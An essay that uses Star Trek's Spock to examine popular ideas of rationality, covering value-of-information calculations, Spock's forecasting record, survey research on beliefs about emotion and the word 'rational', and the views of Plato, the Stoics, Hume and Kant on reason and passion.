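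The shape surrounds a single-celled organism 11,000 miles long, and somebody has to fly a shuttle into it to find out how to kill it. Epsicokhan, in *The Immunity Syndrome*, observes that the core of the story is Kirk's choice of whether to send Spock or McCoy on a mission that will probably be fatal. Kirk sends Spock, who manages to transmit a broken message explaining how to destroy the creature from inside, and the *Enterprise* then does so with antimatter (Great Books Guy, 2022). Kirk risked a friend's life to learn this because he expected to lose the whole ship otherwise.

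Galef compares gathering information to buying a sandwich. A person might spend an extra dollar on a much better sandwich, but not $300 on a slightly better one.

Decision theorists have a formula for the most that information can be worth. They call it the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = Σ P(state) × [best payoff in that state] − [best expected payoff when choosing now]

The first term is the payoff a person can expect if they learn the true state of the world before choosing. The second is the payoff they can expect if they choose without knowing. Suppose option A pays 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, while option B always pays 50. Without further information, A is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 = 60. Someone who could find out first would take A when it was going to pay and B when it wasn't, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4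 × 50 = 80. Perfect information is worth 80 − 60 = 20, so waiting for it makes sense only if waiting costs less than 20.

Real information is rarely perfect, so it is worth less than perfect information. Suppose a test predicts whether A will pay, and is right 80% of the time whether A pays or not. It gives a favorable result with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and A then pays about 86 on average. After an unfavorable result A is worth only about 27, so B is better. Following the test brings in 0.48 × 100 + 0.44 × 50 = 70 on average, compared with 60 for choosing A without it, so the test is worth 10. Information that can't change the choice is worth nothing. If B paid 0 instead of 50, a person would take A whatever they learned, and would have no reason to wait.

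In a 2003 conversation for the website Edge, Gigerenzer described *Homo economicus*, the ideally rational agent of economics textbooks, looking for a wife. He lists every possible woman and every consequence of marrying her, including whether she will still talk to him after the wedding, and estimates the probability and value of each consequence. After years of research, he finds that the woman he chose has already married someone who simply fell in love with her without computing anything.

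Galef replies that a man who wanted the best outcome would have counted the years he spent as a loss. Intelligence Explosion's *Why Spock is Not Rational* agrees and calls the search a failure to calculate the value of information correctly. The formula supports this. Let option A be proposing now and option B staying single, with the payoffs above, and let *p* be the probability that the woman marries someone else while the man investigates. Waiting is then worth 80 − 30*p*, because he loses 50 if she would have made him happy but has married someone else. Proposing at once is worth 60, so he should stop his research and propose if *p* is more than two-thirds.

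Gigerenzer was more careful than this exchange suggests. He attributed the wife search to "standard theory", not to sensible people, and in the same conversation he discussed economists who take limits on time and resources into account. He thinks nobody knows the best solution to most interesting problems, because nobody knows the probabilities. This objection also applies to the proposal example, since the man needs the 0.6 and the 100 to decide whether to investigate, and those are among the things he would be investigating. Gigerenzer tells of a decision theorist who was agonizing over a job offer. When a friend told him to maximize his expected utility, as he taught his students to do, he replied, "Come on, get serious!" The formula still correctly describes what makes waiting worthwhile, but in practice people have to guess the quantities or use a simpler rule, such as taking the first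 option that is good enough.

The cautious Vulcan is sometimes right. In an early episode of *Enterprise*, the crew finds an uncharted Earth-like planet, and T'Pol recommends scanning it from orbit for a week before anyone lands. Captain Archer wants to explore and sends people down without protective suits. The air contains hallucinogens, and the landing party nearly dies. Waiting a week would have done little harm and the scan could well have changed the plan, so by the formula T'Pol gave good advice.

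### Plans with a 10% chance

The logical character also tends to treat a low probability of success as a reason to give up. In "The Corbomite Maneuver" (1966), an alien called Balok says he will destroy the *Enterprise* in a few minutes. According to *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, Spock has no recommendation and says that an outmatched chess player resigns. Kirk decides to bluff, as in poker. He tells Balok that the ship contains "corbomite", a made-up substance that he says will destroy any attacker, and the bluff works.

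The chess comparison fails because the payoffs differ. A player who resigns loses a game that was already lost and saves an hour, whereas a captain who resigns here gets everyone killed. If bluffing has a 10% chance of saving the ship, hiding has 4% and doing nothing has none, then bluffing is the rational choice, even though it will probably fail. A person who accepts only guaranteed success would do nothing, which is the worst option. Even The NESS, which is generally favorable to Spock, is wrong here in saying that a good captain who believed such odds would never take that gamble with the crew's lives at stake, because a good captain would take it whenever the other choices were worse.

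Sometimes the cautious plan is better. A daring plan with a 10% chance of saving five people saves half a person on average, so by that measure a plan that is certain to save one is better. In the backstory of the film *I, Robot* (2004), a robot can rescue either the hero, who has a 45% chance of surviving, or a young girl, who has an 11% chance. It rescues the hero, and he hates robots from then on because he thinks it should have saved the girl. The robot chose correctly if all lives count equally, but someone who valued the girl's life more than about four times as much (45 / 11) should have gone for her. The hero disagrees with the robot's values but thinks he is objecting to its logic.

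TV Tropes adds that reciting bad odds to a frightened crew can lower their chances further, so it makes little sense unless there is a better option. This is fair once the captain has decided, but before that he needs the odds to compare the plans.

When the 10% plan works, the other characters usually take this as proof that the emotional character was right. One success is very weak evidence either way, since a plan with a 10% chance works one time in ten, and a writer will want to show the time it works.

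### Happiness, beauty and other things without a number

In "This Side of Paradise", after the spores have taken effect, Spock ignores his duties to lie in a meadow with a woman who loves him. He tells her that one cloud looks like a dragon. He says he can explain exactly why a rainbow appears, but "considering its beauty has always been out of the question". Kirk finds a way to cure him. Back on the ship, Spock has little to say about the planet except that "for the first time in my life, I was happy".

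The sad ending assumes that a logical person may value only what he can measure, but neither definition of rationality includes that restriction. Knowing how light refracts doesn't stop anyone from enjoying a rainbow. If Spock had really been happy for the first time, then by the standard of instrumental rationality he had learned something important about what is good for him. The obvious next step was to look for a way to be happy without a plant controlling his mind. He might still have decided that his work mattered more. Galef describes this kind of weighing as one of the jobs of reason, as when someone wants both to tell the truth and to be liked and has to decide which matters more at the time.

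In "Amok Time", Spock grins when he finds Kirk alive. He then explains the grin as "quite logical relief" that Starfleet had not lost "a highly proficient captain", but McCoy doesn't believe him.

Galef suspects that the idea of valuing only measurable things comes from economics, where people use money as a stand-in for whatever makes someone better off. She found an anonymous commenter online who imagined a rational driver refusing a beautiful road because another was 0.2 miles shorter and would save 0.015 liters of fuel. That much fuel costs a few cents. An economist would agree that a driver who would pay a dollar to see the view should take the longer road.

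The rule contains some truth, because the expected-utility formula needs a number for every outcome and people don't always have one. Gigerenzer gives the case of a better-paid job that would leave one's children in tears over losing their friends. Some economists think a person can convert both into a common unit, but he says that some people can't, and may end up deciding for one dominant reason. Someone in that position can still take the children into account by asking a rougher question, such as "Would I move for this salary if it were the only attraction?", and may find the answer is clear without any number.

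### Spock's forecasts

Galef also checked how accurate Spock's forecasts are. For her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021), she searched all the transcripts of *Star Trek* episodes and films she could find for his uses of words such as "odds", "probability", "chance", "definitely" and "probably". She then recorded each prediction that turned out true or false. Marginal Revolution's *How rational was Spock?* quotes an interview in which she reports that events he calls "impossible" happen 83% of the time. The more confident he is that something will happen, the less likely it is to happen.

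Galef was testing Spock's calibration, the match between how confident he says he is and how often he is right. By her definition, a perfectly calibrated person's "70% sure" claims are correct 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. A person who knows very little can still be calibrated if they say how little they know. Spock does worse than such a person, since a viewer who knew nothing about space would do better by betting against him whenever he was certain.

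Figures like these are based on few forecasts, and a rate of 83% could come from five events out of six. In *Comparing Spock's predictions to a coin flip*, g-leech coded 24 of Spock's forecasts as numbers, with 0 for "impossible", 75% for "likely" and 99.5% for near certainty. Seven of the eight events Spock called "impossible" happened, but only one of the five he considered nearly certain did.

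The program computes a Brier score, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Spock gets 0.57. Reversing all his forecasts, so that 10% becomes 90%, would improve his score to about 0.29, which is still worse than saying 50% every time, because his less confident forecasts were in the right direction. Two of the five events he rated at 10% or 25% happened, as did four of the six he rated between 75% and 82.5%. Nearly all of the damage to his score comes from the thirteen forecasts in which he was certain or almost certain.

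Spock is also falsely precise. In "Errand of Mercy" (1967), he puts the odds against himself and Kirk at "approximately 7,824.7 to 1", and they survive. Nobody could know the odds to five figures in the middle of a war on a strange planet. Scholars Online's *Mr. Spock, Pseudo-scientist* says this kind of precision destroys his credibility as a scientist, though it grants that he usually did reasonably well when he had to make command decisions.

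Galef's harshest criticism is that Spock doesn't learn. In Jackson's *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality*, she says that when a prediction fails, he in effect shrugs and says the world didn't behave properly. Anyone can wrongly call something "impossible" once, but a person who cared about accuracy would start saying "unlikely" after the fifth time.

The NESS blames the writing rather than Spock's philosophy. Having him announce terrible odds is an easy way to create tension, but the writers did it so often that viewers learned he was always wrong, and it stopped working. If he had usually been right, his warnings would have frightened people.

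### The forecasts nobody saw

*In Defence of Spock*, a tongue-in-cheek post on LessWrong, argues that the show gives an unfair record of Spock's predictions. It appeals to Berkson's paradox, in which two things seem related only because of how the cases were selected. Television shows the exciting cases. When Spock correctly says that something is impossible, there is no episode about it, so viewers see his mistakes but not his correct forecasts.

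The choice of which events to show can make a reliable forecaster look unreliable. Suppose that over his career Spock calls a thousand things impossible and is right about 990 of them. If the episodes include all ten mistakes but only two of the correct calls, viewers would see him get ten of twelve forecasts wrong, a failure rate of 83%, when his actual failure rate is 1%.

One reader replied to the post that the forecasts on screen matter most, and that someone who correctly predicts 365 sunrises but misses one asteroid impact is a bad forecaster, despite being right 99.7% of the time. Missing an event that nobody had any evidence for is bad luck, but the objection does point to a real weakness in the defense. If Spock is reliable on quiet days and unreliable in emergencies, he ought to notice and be less sure of himself in emergencies. Selection can explain why viewers see so many errors,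 but not why he never mentions the earlier ones. Another reader took Kirk's repeated overruling of Spock as strong evidence that Kirk doesn't trust his numbers. That argument is weaker, because the writers choose to show Kirk overruling Spock for the same reason they choose to show Spock's forecasts failing.

Another problem with this defense is that Spock is fictional and has no career off screen, so the thousand forecasts don't exist. The defense is still a good reason not to draw conclusions about careful reasoners from his record, but it gives little reason to think he is good at forecasting. Viewers also still form their idea of a logical person from the twelve forecasts they see.

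Galef's search for words like "odds" and "probably" will tend to miss judgments that Spock makes without them, and TV Tropes lists several good ones. In "Space Seed" (1967), other crew members romanticize Khan, a tyrant from the past whom they have revived, but Spock sees that he is dangerous. In "Court Martial" (1967), the ship's computer records seem to prove that Kirk caused an officer's death. Spock at first finds no fault in the computer, but he still believes Kirk is innocent because he has watched him keep his head in many crises, and Spock turns out to be right. Here he predicts a human being's behavior from long experience, which he fails to do in "The Galileo Seven". Even in "Where No Man Has Gone Before", which opens with his defeat at chess, he is the first to see that Kirk's friend Gary Mitchell, who is acquiring godlike powers, must be stopped. Kirk nearly waits too long out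 of affection.

Scientific American's *The Cognitive Science of Star Trek* objects that complaints like Galef's miss what these stories do well, which is staging moral conflicts. "The City on the Edge of Forever" (1967) is a fair example. Kirk has traveled to the 1930s and fallen in love with a woman who must die in a road accident for history to take its proper course. Spock works out what the choice is, Kirk lets her die, and Spock clearly sympathizes with him. The story is better because neither character is a fool.

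### Are Vulcans better than Spock?

Another defense is that critics have misread the Vulcans. *On Straw Vulcan Rationality*, also a playful LessWrong post, points to the Vulcans' violent past and says that they master strong emotions rather than lack them. On this account, Spock is bad at being a Vulcan. Other children bullied him for his human half, and he has spent his life trying to be more Vulcan than anyone else, which makes him cold. A Vulcan who had properly learned Surak's teaching would understand emotions without being controlled by them.

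*In Defence of Spock* also cites *cthia*, a Vulcan word from the novel *Spock's World* that means seeing things as they are rather than as one would like them to be. That is almost a definition of epistemic rationality, and would make "illogical" a clumsy translation. But as one reader objected, the people who wrote the episodes weren't working from the novel.

The on-screen evidence is mixed. The weeping in "The Naked Time" and the violence of early Vulcan history support the claim that Vulcans have strong feelings. But the full Vulcans in the series often behave much as Spock does. Readers of the post brought up T'Pol, who is baffled by her emotional shipmates, and Spock's father, Sarek, whose frustration and contempt show through his calm. In *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979), Spock tries to complete *kolinahr*, a ritual meant to remove all emotion. The post argues, with some admitted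 confusion, that the wisest Vulcans would think this misguided, but in the film the ritual's masters are plainly figures of authority. In the animated series *Lower Decks*, T'Lyn's Vulcan captain transfers her off his ship because she relies on intuition, which he regards as an emotional outburst. There the culture itself confuses intuition with emotion. The strongest evidence in the Vulcans' defense is "Fusion" (2002), an episode of *Enterprise* about Vulcans who think that emotion in moderation does no harm, but other Vulcans regard them as outcasts.

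One reader of the post made the sharper objection that if a Vulcan who feels emotions acts exactly like one who doesn't, then "mastering" an emotion only means ignoring it. Such a person would never check the door out of fear or stop to help out of pity. This would be a bad policy for anyone whose emotions were sometimes right about the situation. *Spock and the Myth of "Emotion Versus Logic"* criticizes Vulcan philosophy on similar grounds, quoting the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Paul Ekman, who say that emotions "organize—rather than disrupt—rational thinking".

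The Vulcans' policy may still make sense for Vulcans. If their emotions are as violent as their history suggests, ignoring them may well produce better results than heeding them, just as a person might reasonably disconnect a badly faulty smoke alarm. The same reader found this premise contrived. Even if one accepts it, it has very little bearing on people, whose emotions are much more often responses to something real.

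## What people outside fiction believe about reason and feeling

Writers often assert that the public shares the view behind Spock, that being rational means suppressing emotion. The Atlantic's *A Rational Case for Following Your Emotions* describes emotion and rationality as "often mutually exclusive" in the popular American imagination. Dean Burnett (2023), in *Emotions: an essential part of science*, similarly claims that "countless people" think emotions and science don't mix, and points to Spock, Sheldon Cooper and the BBC's Sherlock. But characters are poor evidence of what audiences believe, because people can enjoy Spock without wanting to live like him.

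### Whether people think emotion helps

In *Data versus Spock*, Karnaze and Levine (2018) made what they describe as the first attempt to measure how many people agree with Spock about emotion. They contrasted his view with that of Data, the android who wants feelings, and asked 630 undergraduates at a university in southern California to rate eight statements. Four statements, such as "Feelings give direction to life" and "I learn through my feelings", described emotion as a help. The other four, such as "Feelings are a weakness humans have" and "One should never be guided by emotions", described it as a hindrance.

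On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave the "helps" statements an average rating of 3.89 and the "hinders" statements 2.37, so the typical student sided with Data. About 80% of the students were women, so the averages mostly reflect women's answers, but the men also tended to side with Data, averaging 3.76 for "helps" and 2.57 for "hinders". Asian and Hispanic students agreed with the "hinders" statements somewhat more than White students did, though all three groups averaged well below the midpoint of 3.

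The two views are only partly opposed. Students who agreed more with one tended to agree less with the other, but the correlation was only −0.41, and the answers fitted two separate scales better than a single scale running from Spock to Data. This makes sense because a student can believe both that love gives life direction and that panic ruins exams.

The wording probably favored Data. Another "helps" statement, that the variety of human feelings makes life more interesting, is a weak claim, while the word "never" makes the statement about being guided by emotions a strong one. Someone who thinks feelings make life worth living but should stay out of important decisions could score high on "helps" and fairly low on "hinders". The averages are good evidence that these students didn't despise emotion, but weaker evidence that they thought it improves judgment.

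Karnaze and Levine also gave the students a reasoning test, which they introduced as a difficult "IQ test". It had a 16-minute countdown and consisted of anagrams and of verbal and mathematical problems adapted from a graduate admissions exam. Students who agreed more that emotion helps scored slightly higher (β = 0.12). A rating half a point higher went with about a quarter of a question more, out of nine. Students who felt more threatened by the test scored lower, and this association was stronger (β = −0.27). Agreement that emotion hinders was unrelated to the scores.

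Karnaze and Levine suggest that people who regard stress as useful waste less attention worrying about it. That is plausible, and the small link remained when they controlled for students' grades and initial mood. But they didn't change anyone's beliefs in these analyses, so the link could come from something else that differs between the students.

Beliefs about emotion were more closely related to how students said they handled it. Those who thought emotion helps reported more reappraisal, or rethinking the situation (β = 0.22). Those who thought it hinders reported more suppression, such as keeping their emotions to themselves (β = 0.41), which is roughly what one would expect of Spock. These students also felt less supported by family and friends, and their greater use of suppression statistically accounted for that link.

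Karnaze and Levine conclude that a positive view of emotion is the more logical one to hold, which goes beyond their evidence. Students who were in a bad mood at the start agreed more that emotion hinders, and a lonely or anxious person has good reason to think poorly of their feelings. Karnaze and Levine also tested models in which happiness and support came before the beliefs, and these fitted less well. But the students gave all their answers in one sitting, so comparing models can't establish which came first. The paper lists its correlational design, student sample and shortage of men as limitations.

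### Women and the word "emotional"

People may value their own feelings and still use "emotional" as a criticism of someone else. Karnaze and Levine mention that speakers use the word to dismiss the concerns of women, minorities, children and poor people. *Words Like Weapons* cites research finding that one in eight Americans thinks women are too emotional to be in politics.

Frasca, Leskinen and Warner, who wrote that paper, tested whether the label affects how people judge an argument. In their first experiment, 86 people read about a disagreement in which someone tells either a woman or a man to "calm down". Readers thought the argument less legitimate when it came from the woman, apparently because they saw her as more emotional. A second experiment, with 126 people and new stories that explicitly called the character "emotional", gave the same result. A third, with 251 people, used video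 instead of written stories and found no such effect.

The researchers suggest that the label does more harm in writing, such as emails and text messages, where readers can't observe the person. This could be right, since viewers can see whether someone is shouting. But the experiment that failed was also the largest, and small studies are more likely to produce effects that later studies don't find. The result for written messages needs to be repeated in a larger study before anyone can rely on it.

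Research on emotion at work has also given mixed results. *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace* describes a study titled "She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day", which found that people explain a man's display of emotion by his situation and a woman's by her character. In *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race*, participants gave the lowest status to women who expressed anger, whether the women were Black or White. They also rated angry employees of either sex as more competent than sad ones, so they didn't treat all emotion as a sign of incompetence. But *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger During the Era of #MeToo* reports that people judged such anger favorably, contrary to what earlier research had suggested. Attitudes may have changed, or the effect may depend heavily on what the woman is angry about.

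If people do discount arguments in this way, they are making a mistake in epistemic rationality. Suppose an engineer raises her voice while saying that a bridge design has too little steel. Her tone is at most weak evidence about the steel, so anyone who wants to know whether she is right should check the calculations.

### How people say they would decide

People can value emotion without wanting to base their decisions on it. Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, asked 3,517 adults in 12 countries, including members of two Indigenous communities in the Amazon, how they would prefer to decide in everyday dilemmas. In one, a man must use the money from selling his grandfather's land to buy his family either an orchard or a herd of animals. In another, a farmer must decide whether to help a neighbor plant his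 field, even though doing so would hurt the farmer's own harvest.

For each dilemma, participants chose whether to follow a gut feeling, reason it through alone, take friends' advice, or ask strangers and follow the most common answer. In the first and largest round of the study, reasoning alone was the most popular choice everywhere, ranging from 37% of answers among Tamil and Meitei speakers in India to 60% among English-speaking South Africans. Gut feeling always came second, ranging from 23% in China to 40% in Canada. Friends' advice got 9% to 22%, and strangers' advice got 2% to 12%.

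The researchers had made the choice artificially stark by saying that the person who follows a gut feeling does so even against their own reasoning, and that the person who reasons ignores their gut. When they left these conditions out in a later round, deliberation still came first in every sample except the Hindi speakers in India, who preferred intuition, but that sample had only 56 people.

These numbers give the popular view some support, since most people rank reasoning above gut feeling. But in most places, between a quarter and two-fifths of the answers favored a gut feeling even when it contradicted the person's own reasoning. Very few people would say that nobody should ever decide that way.

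The study can't show whether people were choosing intuition or emotion, because its first option describes a person attending to both a gut feeling and their emotions. The wording combines the two, as the popular view does. A chess master's calm hunch and a frightened parent's refusal to let a child travel would both count as the first option.

Participants may also have given the answers that sound best. They most often named deliberation as the wisest method too, and they expected other people in their culture to ask friends about as often as they decided alone. Either they misjudged those people, or many of those people would act differently from how they tell researchers they would. Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemmas were hypothetical, that the samples don't represent whole nations, and that people may have said what they thought scientists wanted to hear.

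Whether people prefer intuition or deliberation also depends on the decision. Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, summarize several earlier studies. In one, Inbar and colleagues asked Americans about choices such as which apartment to rent or which dish to order. Respondents thought deliberation suited problems with several steps or an objectively better answer, and intuition suited matters of taste. Other researchers found that people favor intuition when they see a choice as expressing who they really are, or when they consider themselves experts. The finding about experts fits Gigerenzer's emphasis on experience. Christopher Hsee and colleagues also found stable differences between people. Those who put "hard" facts above feelings save more money and give less to charities that make emotional appeals.

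### Distrust of people who calculate

Viewers of *Star Trek* are meant to find it unpleasant when Spock works out the odds while a friend is in danger. Experiments suggest that people sometimes react the same way outside fiction, especially when someone is calculating what they themselves could lose.

Jordan and colleagues, in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), ran two experiments in which one player could pay to help another and could find out the exact cost before deciding. The researchers recorded whether the helper looked at the cost in the first experiment, and how long the helper spent considering it in the second. Observers put more trust in people who helped without calculating, and those people were in fact more trustworthy. Players also calculated less when they knew that others could see how they decided.

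A friend who asks how much trouble a favor will be probably has a limit, and is more likely to refuse a demanding favor than a friend who never asks. Asking is therefore evidence about a person's motives, and it can be rational for observers to trust that person a little less. This is true even if calculating doesn't make anyone a worse judge of the situation.

It is still unclear how strong the effect is. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from one leading journal, usually with much larger samples, and 14 replicated. According to *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, the experiment by Jordan and colleagues was among those that did not. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result from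 each paper, so the failure doesn't apply to everything Jordan and colleagues reported.

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, also found that helping without checking the cost is a sign of trustworthiness, but their evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed. They also studied people who paid to punish a cheat, and found that those who skipped the cost check were no more trustworthy than those who made it. They had expected observers to approve of punishers who first checked how much harm they would do, since a decent person might hesitate before hurting somebody, but the results were inconclusive.

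Moral dilemmas show a similar pattern. In research by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, observers choosing a friend or spouse strongly preferred people who refused to harm someone to increase overall welfare over people who accepted it. When the dilemma was about whether to treat everyone's welfare equally, observers choosing a boss or political leader had a weaker preference, or none, for the person who wouldn't treat it equally. People seem to want a spouse who gives them special weight, and they can reasonably want something different from a political leader. This preference is about whose interests a person counts, and has little to do with whether they have feelings.

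### What people mean by "rational"

The everyday meaning of "rational" explains much of the popular view. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked American and Canadian internet users for three words describing people who behave rationally and three describing people who behave reasonably. Both descriptions included thoughtfulness, calm and intelligence. But participants more often described the rational person as logical, analytical and suppressing emotion, and the reasonable person as honest, kind and fair. They also thought that society sees the rational person as more selfish.

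The researchers found the same division in ordinary writing. In more than five billion words of online news, they compared the hundred nouns that most often follow "rational" with the hundred that most often follow "reasonable". A third of the nouns after "rational" concerned the individual or something abstract, compared with 6% of those after "reasonable". Only 4% of the nouns after "rational" concerned circumstances or other people, as "precaution" does, compared with 40% of those after "reasonable". Journalists were also more likely to write "the" before phrases like "rational decision" and "a" before phrases like "reasonable decision", as though there were only one rational choice but several reasonable ones. The nouns differed in a similar way in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian books.

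Grossmann and colleagues then used the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Participants expected a reasonable person to give between 7% and 20% more than a rational one, and said they themselves would give an amount in between. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, but only 190 expected a rational person to.

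Maximizing expected utility doesn't require a player to keep the money. Someone who would be happier with a fair split than with an extra $5 maximizes utility by splitting the money. Participants were using "rational" to mean pursuing one's own material gain, which is narrower than instrumental rationality. Economics teaching may have contributed to this usage. When the researchers repeated the game in Pakistan, street merchants and rural people who mostly barter expected clearly different amounts from a rational person and a reasonable one, while bank employees expected less of a difference. But the more educated participants were closer to expecting the reasonable person to keep the money too, so education seems to have made them less inclined to distinguish the words.

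The word "rational" can slightly affect what people do. Over a thousand participants recalled either a rational or a reasonable action from their own lives, then played the Dictator Game. Those who recalled a reasonable action gave $4.28 on average, and those who recalled a rational one gave $3.96. Advice to "be rational" may therefore nudge some people toward self-interest.

People think that reasonable judgment takes deliberation, as rational judgment does, but that it also takes other people into account. The 2025 research on the two words counts against the explanation that people simply take "rational" to mean thinking and "reasonable" to mean feeling. When Grossmann and colleagues asked people to describe someone with sound judgment, those who used either word were more likely to pair it with "thoughtful" than with "intuitive". In a Chinese sample of 697, no intuitive quality was among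 the 25 most common descriptions of either kind of person. These participants too expected a rational person to share less money, 29 units out of 100, against 46 for a reasonable person and 35 for themselves.

People still consider "rational" a compliment. In the same research, American and Canadian participants rated both the rational and the reasonable person above the midpoint of the scale on every quality, including kindness, although they rated the reasonable person kinder. In the 2020 experiments, participants choosing representatives for games, negotiations and legal disputes preferred a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side, evidently because they thought a rational agent would be good at winning.

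Almost none of this amounts to rejecting emotion. When 465 people each listed five adjectives for a person of sound judgment, the most common were "intelligent", "smart", "thoughtful" and "wise". "Rational" came fifth. "Honest", "calm" and "trustworthy" were also in the top ten, and calm people can feel a great deal. The students in Karnaze and Levine's study mostly thought feelings were valuable. Even the participants who preferred deliberation preferred it for particular problems, and did not suggest that the person deciding should stop caring about the outcome.

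People do seem to share *Star Trek*'s vocabulary, in which "rational" suggests coldness and self-interest. These samples were students, internet users and volunteers, not national cross-sections, so the general public may be more or less Spock-like than they were. But the difference in wording matters in ordinary life. A woman whose friend tells her to "be rational" about her divorce may hear advice to stop grieving and fight for the house, when the friend only meant that she should read the agreement before signing it.

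## Whether emotions can be rational, and whether reason can set goals without them

Telling someone to be rational about a divorce assumes that reason and feeling are separate and that one can govern the other. That idea goes back at least to Plato. In the fourth book of the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates argues for it using the case of a thirsty man who refuses to drink. He says nothing can act in opposite ways toward the same object at the same time with the same part of itself. An archer who seems to push the bow away and pull it closer at once is pushing with one hand and pulling with the other. So if something in the thirsty man urges him to drink and something else forbids it, his soul must have at least two parts. Socrates calls the part that calculates rational, and the part that thirsts and lusts appetitive.

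Socrates tells a story to show that anger belongs to neither reason nor desire. A man called Leontius saw corpses lying at the place of execution and wanted to look at them, but the wish disgusted him. He resisted for a while, then ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. Because Leontius is angry with his own desire, Socrates concludes that anger can't be a desire. It isn't reason either, because small children are full of rage long before they can reason. Plato therefore gives the soul a third part, spirit, which he thinks supports reason in a well-brought-up person. He says that someone who believes he has been wronged will endure hunger and cold until he wins or until reason calls him back, as a shepherd calls a dog.

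Plato's rational person still needs emotion. Reason rules because it is wise and looks ahead for the whole soul, but it relies on spirit, the part that feels anger, to carry out its decisions. When a soldier has worked out that he should hold his position, Plato credits spirit with keeping him there while he is in pain.

The example of the thirsty man who refuses to drink proves less than Socrates wants, though. Suppose he refuses because the water is dirty. Reason tells him that dirty water causes illness, but this stops him only because he doesn't want to be ill. The conflict is then between two desires, and his desire to stay well is stronger than his desire to drink.

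### The Stoics on mistaken judgments

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC, and most of the early Stoics rejected Plato's division. They thought that a passion, such as fear or grief, is the reasoning mind itself reasoning badly. In *Stoic Doctrines (2)*, part of his ancient lives of the philosophers, Diogenes Laertius reports that Chrysippus, the school's third head, held that the passions are judgments. Greed, for instance, is the opinion that money is a fine thing.

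The Stoics thought such opinions false. As Dirk Baltzly explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Stoicism, they held that something truly good must benefit its owner in all circumstances. Money doesn't, since a person might spend it on heroin, and the Stoics applied the same argument to health and reputation. Only virtue, in their view, always benefits its owner. They thought health was normally worth choosing over illness but that losing it was not really an evil, so anyone terrified of losing it had made a mistake about value.

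People often take the Stoic ideal of freedom from passions as a call for numbness, and the English word "apathetic" comes from the Greek word for that ideal. Baltzly explains that the word originally meant not being at the mercy of one's reactions, rather than not caring. The Stoics compared a passion to running down a slope so steep that the runner can't stop or turn. They objected to this loss of control, but thought the wise person still feels joy, caution and "wishing", which includes kindness and warmth. Diogenes Laertius adds that a bad person can also be free of passions, but only through callousness, which the Stoics did not admire. In Book III of his *Discourses*, the Stoic teacher Epictetus says that he ought not to be without passions "like a statue", because he has duties as a son, a father and a citizen. Becker, in *Stoic Emotion*, complains that critics of the Stoics still routinely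 portray the sage as detached and almost unfeeling.

The Stoics held that fear, desire and pleasure each have a good counterpart but distress has none, so the wise person never grieves. They also ruled out pity, which Diogenes Laertius lists as a kind of grief. Epictetus recommends a daily exercise of examining everyone one meets. On meeting a man mourning his child, the student should tell himself that death is outside anyone's control and therefore not an evil. Few parents would accept this, and they don't have to unless they also accept that only virtue is good.

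In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum agrees with the Stoics that emotions are judgments of value about things that people don't fully control and that matter to how their own lives go. But she rejects the Stoic claim that these judgments are always false. Her main example is her grief when her mother died, which contained the true judgment that someone of great importance to her was gone forever.

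### Hume and Kant on what moves the will

David Hume thought that Plato and the Stoics had misdescribed the conflict between reason and the passions. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. By "passions" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger.

Hume describes two kinds of reasoning. One works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, but a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle a debt. The other discovers causes and effects, and people have no interest in knowing that one thing causes another if they are indifferent to both. A hungry man can work out where to find fruit by reasoning, but reasoning doesn't make him want it. Hume then argues that only an opposing impulse can hold back an impulse, so if reason can't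 supply impulses, it can't oppose a passion. He concludes, in his best-known sentence, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume then has to explain why people feel that reason and passion fight. He answers that some passions, such as love of life, kindness to children, and a general wish for what is good, are so calm that people barely feel them. Reasoning is calm too, so people mistake these passions for reason. For Hume, "strength of mind" means that calm passions prevail over violent ones. The man who won't drink dirty water has it, and so, on Hume's account, would a Vulcan who keeps his temper because his ancestors nearly killed each other off.

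Hume thinks a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. He accepts the awkward consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, a madman who wants a nuclear war and knows which button starts it is cruel, but he hasn't made an error in reasoning.

Immanuel Kant took the opposite view in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He agreed that much practical reasoning only tells people how to get what they already want, but he thought moral reasoning was different. Suppose a man needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone in need do the same. He couldn't, because nobody would then believe such promises and his own would get him nothing. The man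 can work this out without consulting his desires, and Kant thinks it gives him a reason not to make the promise even though he still wants the money.

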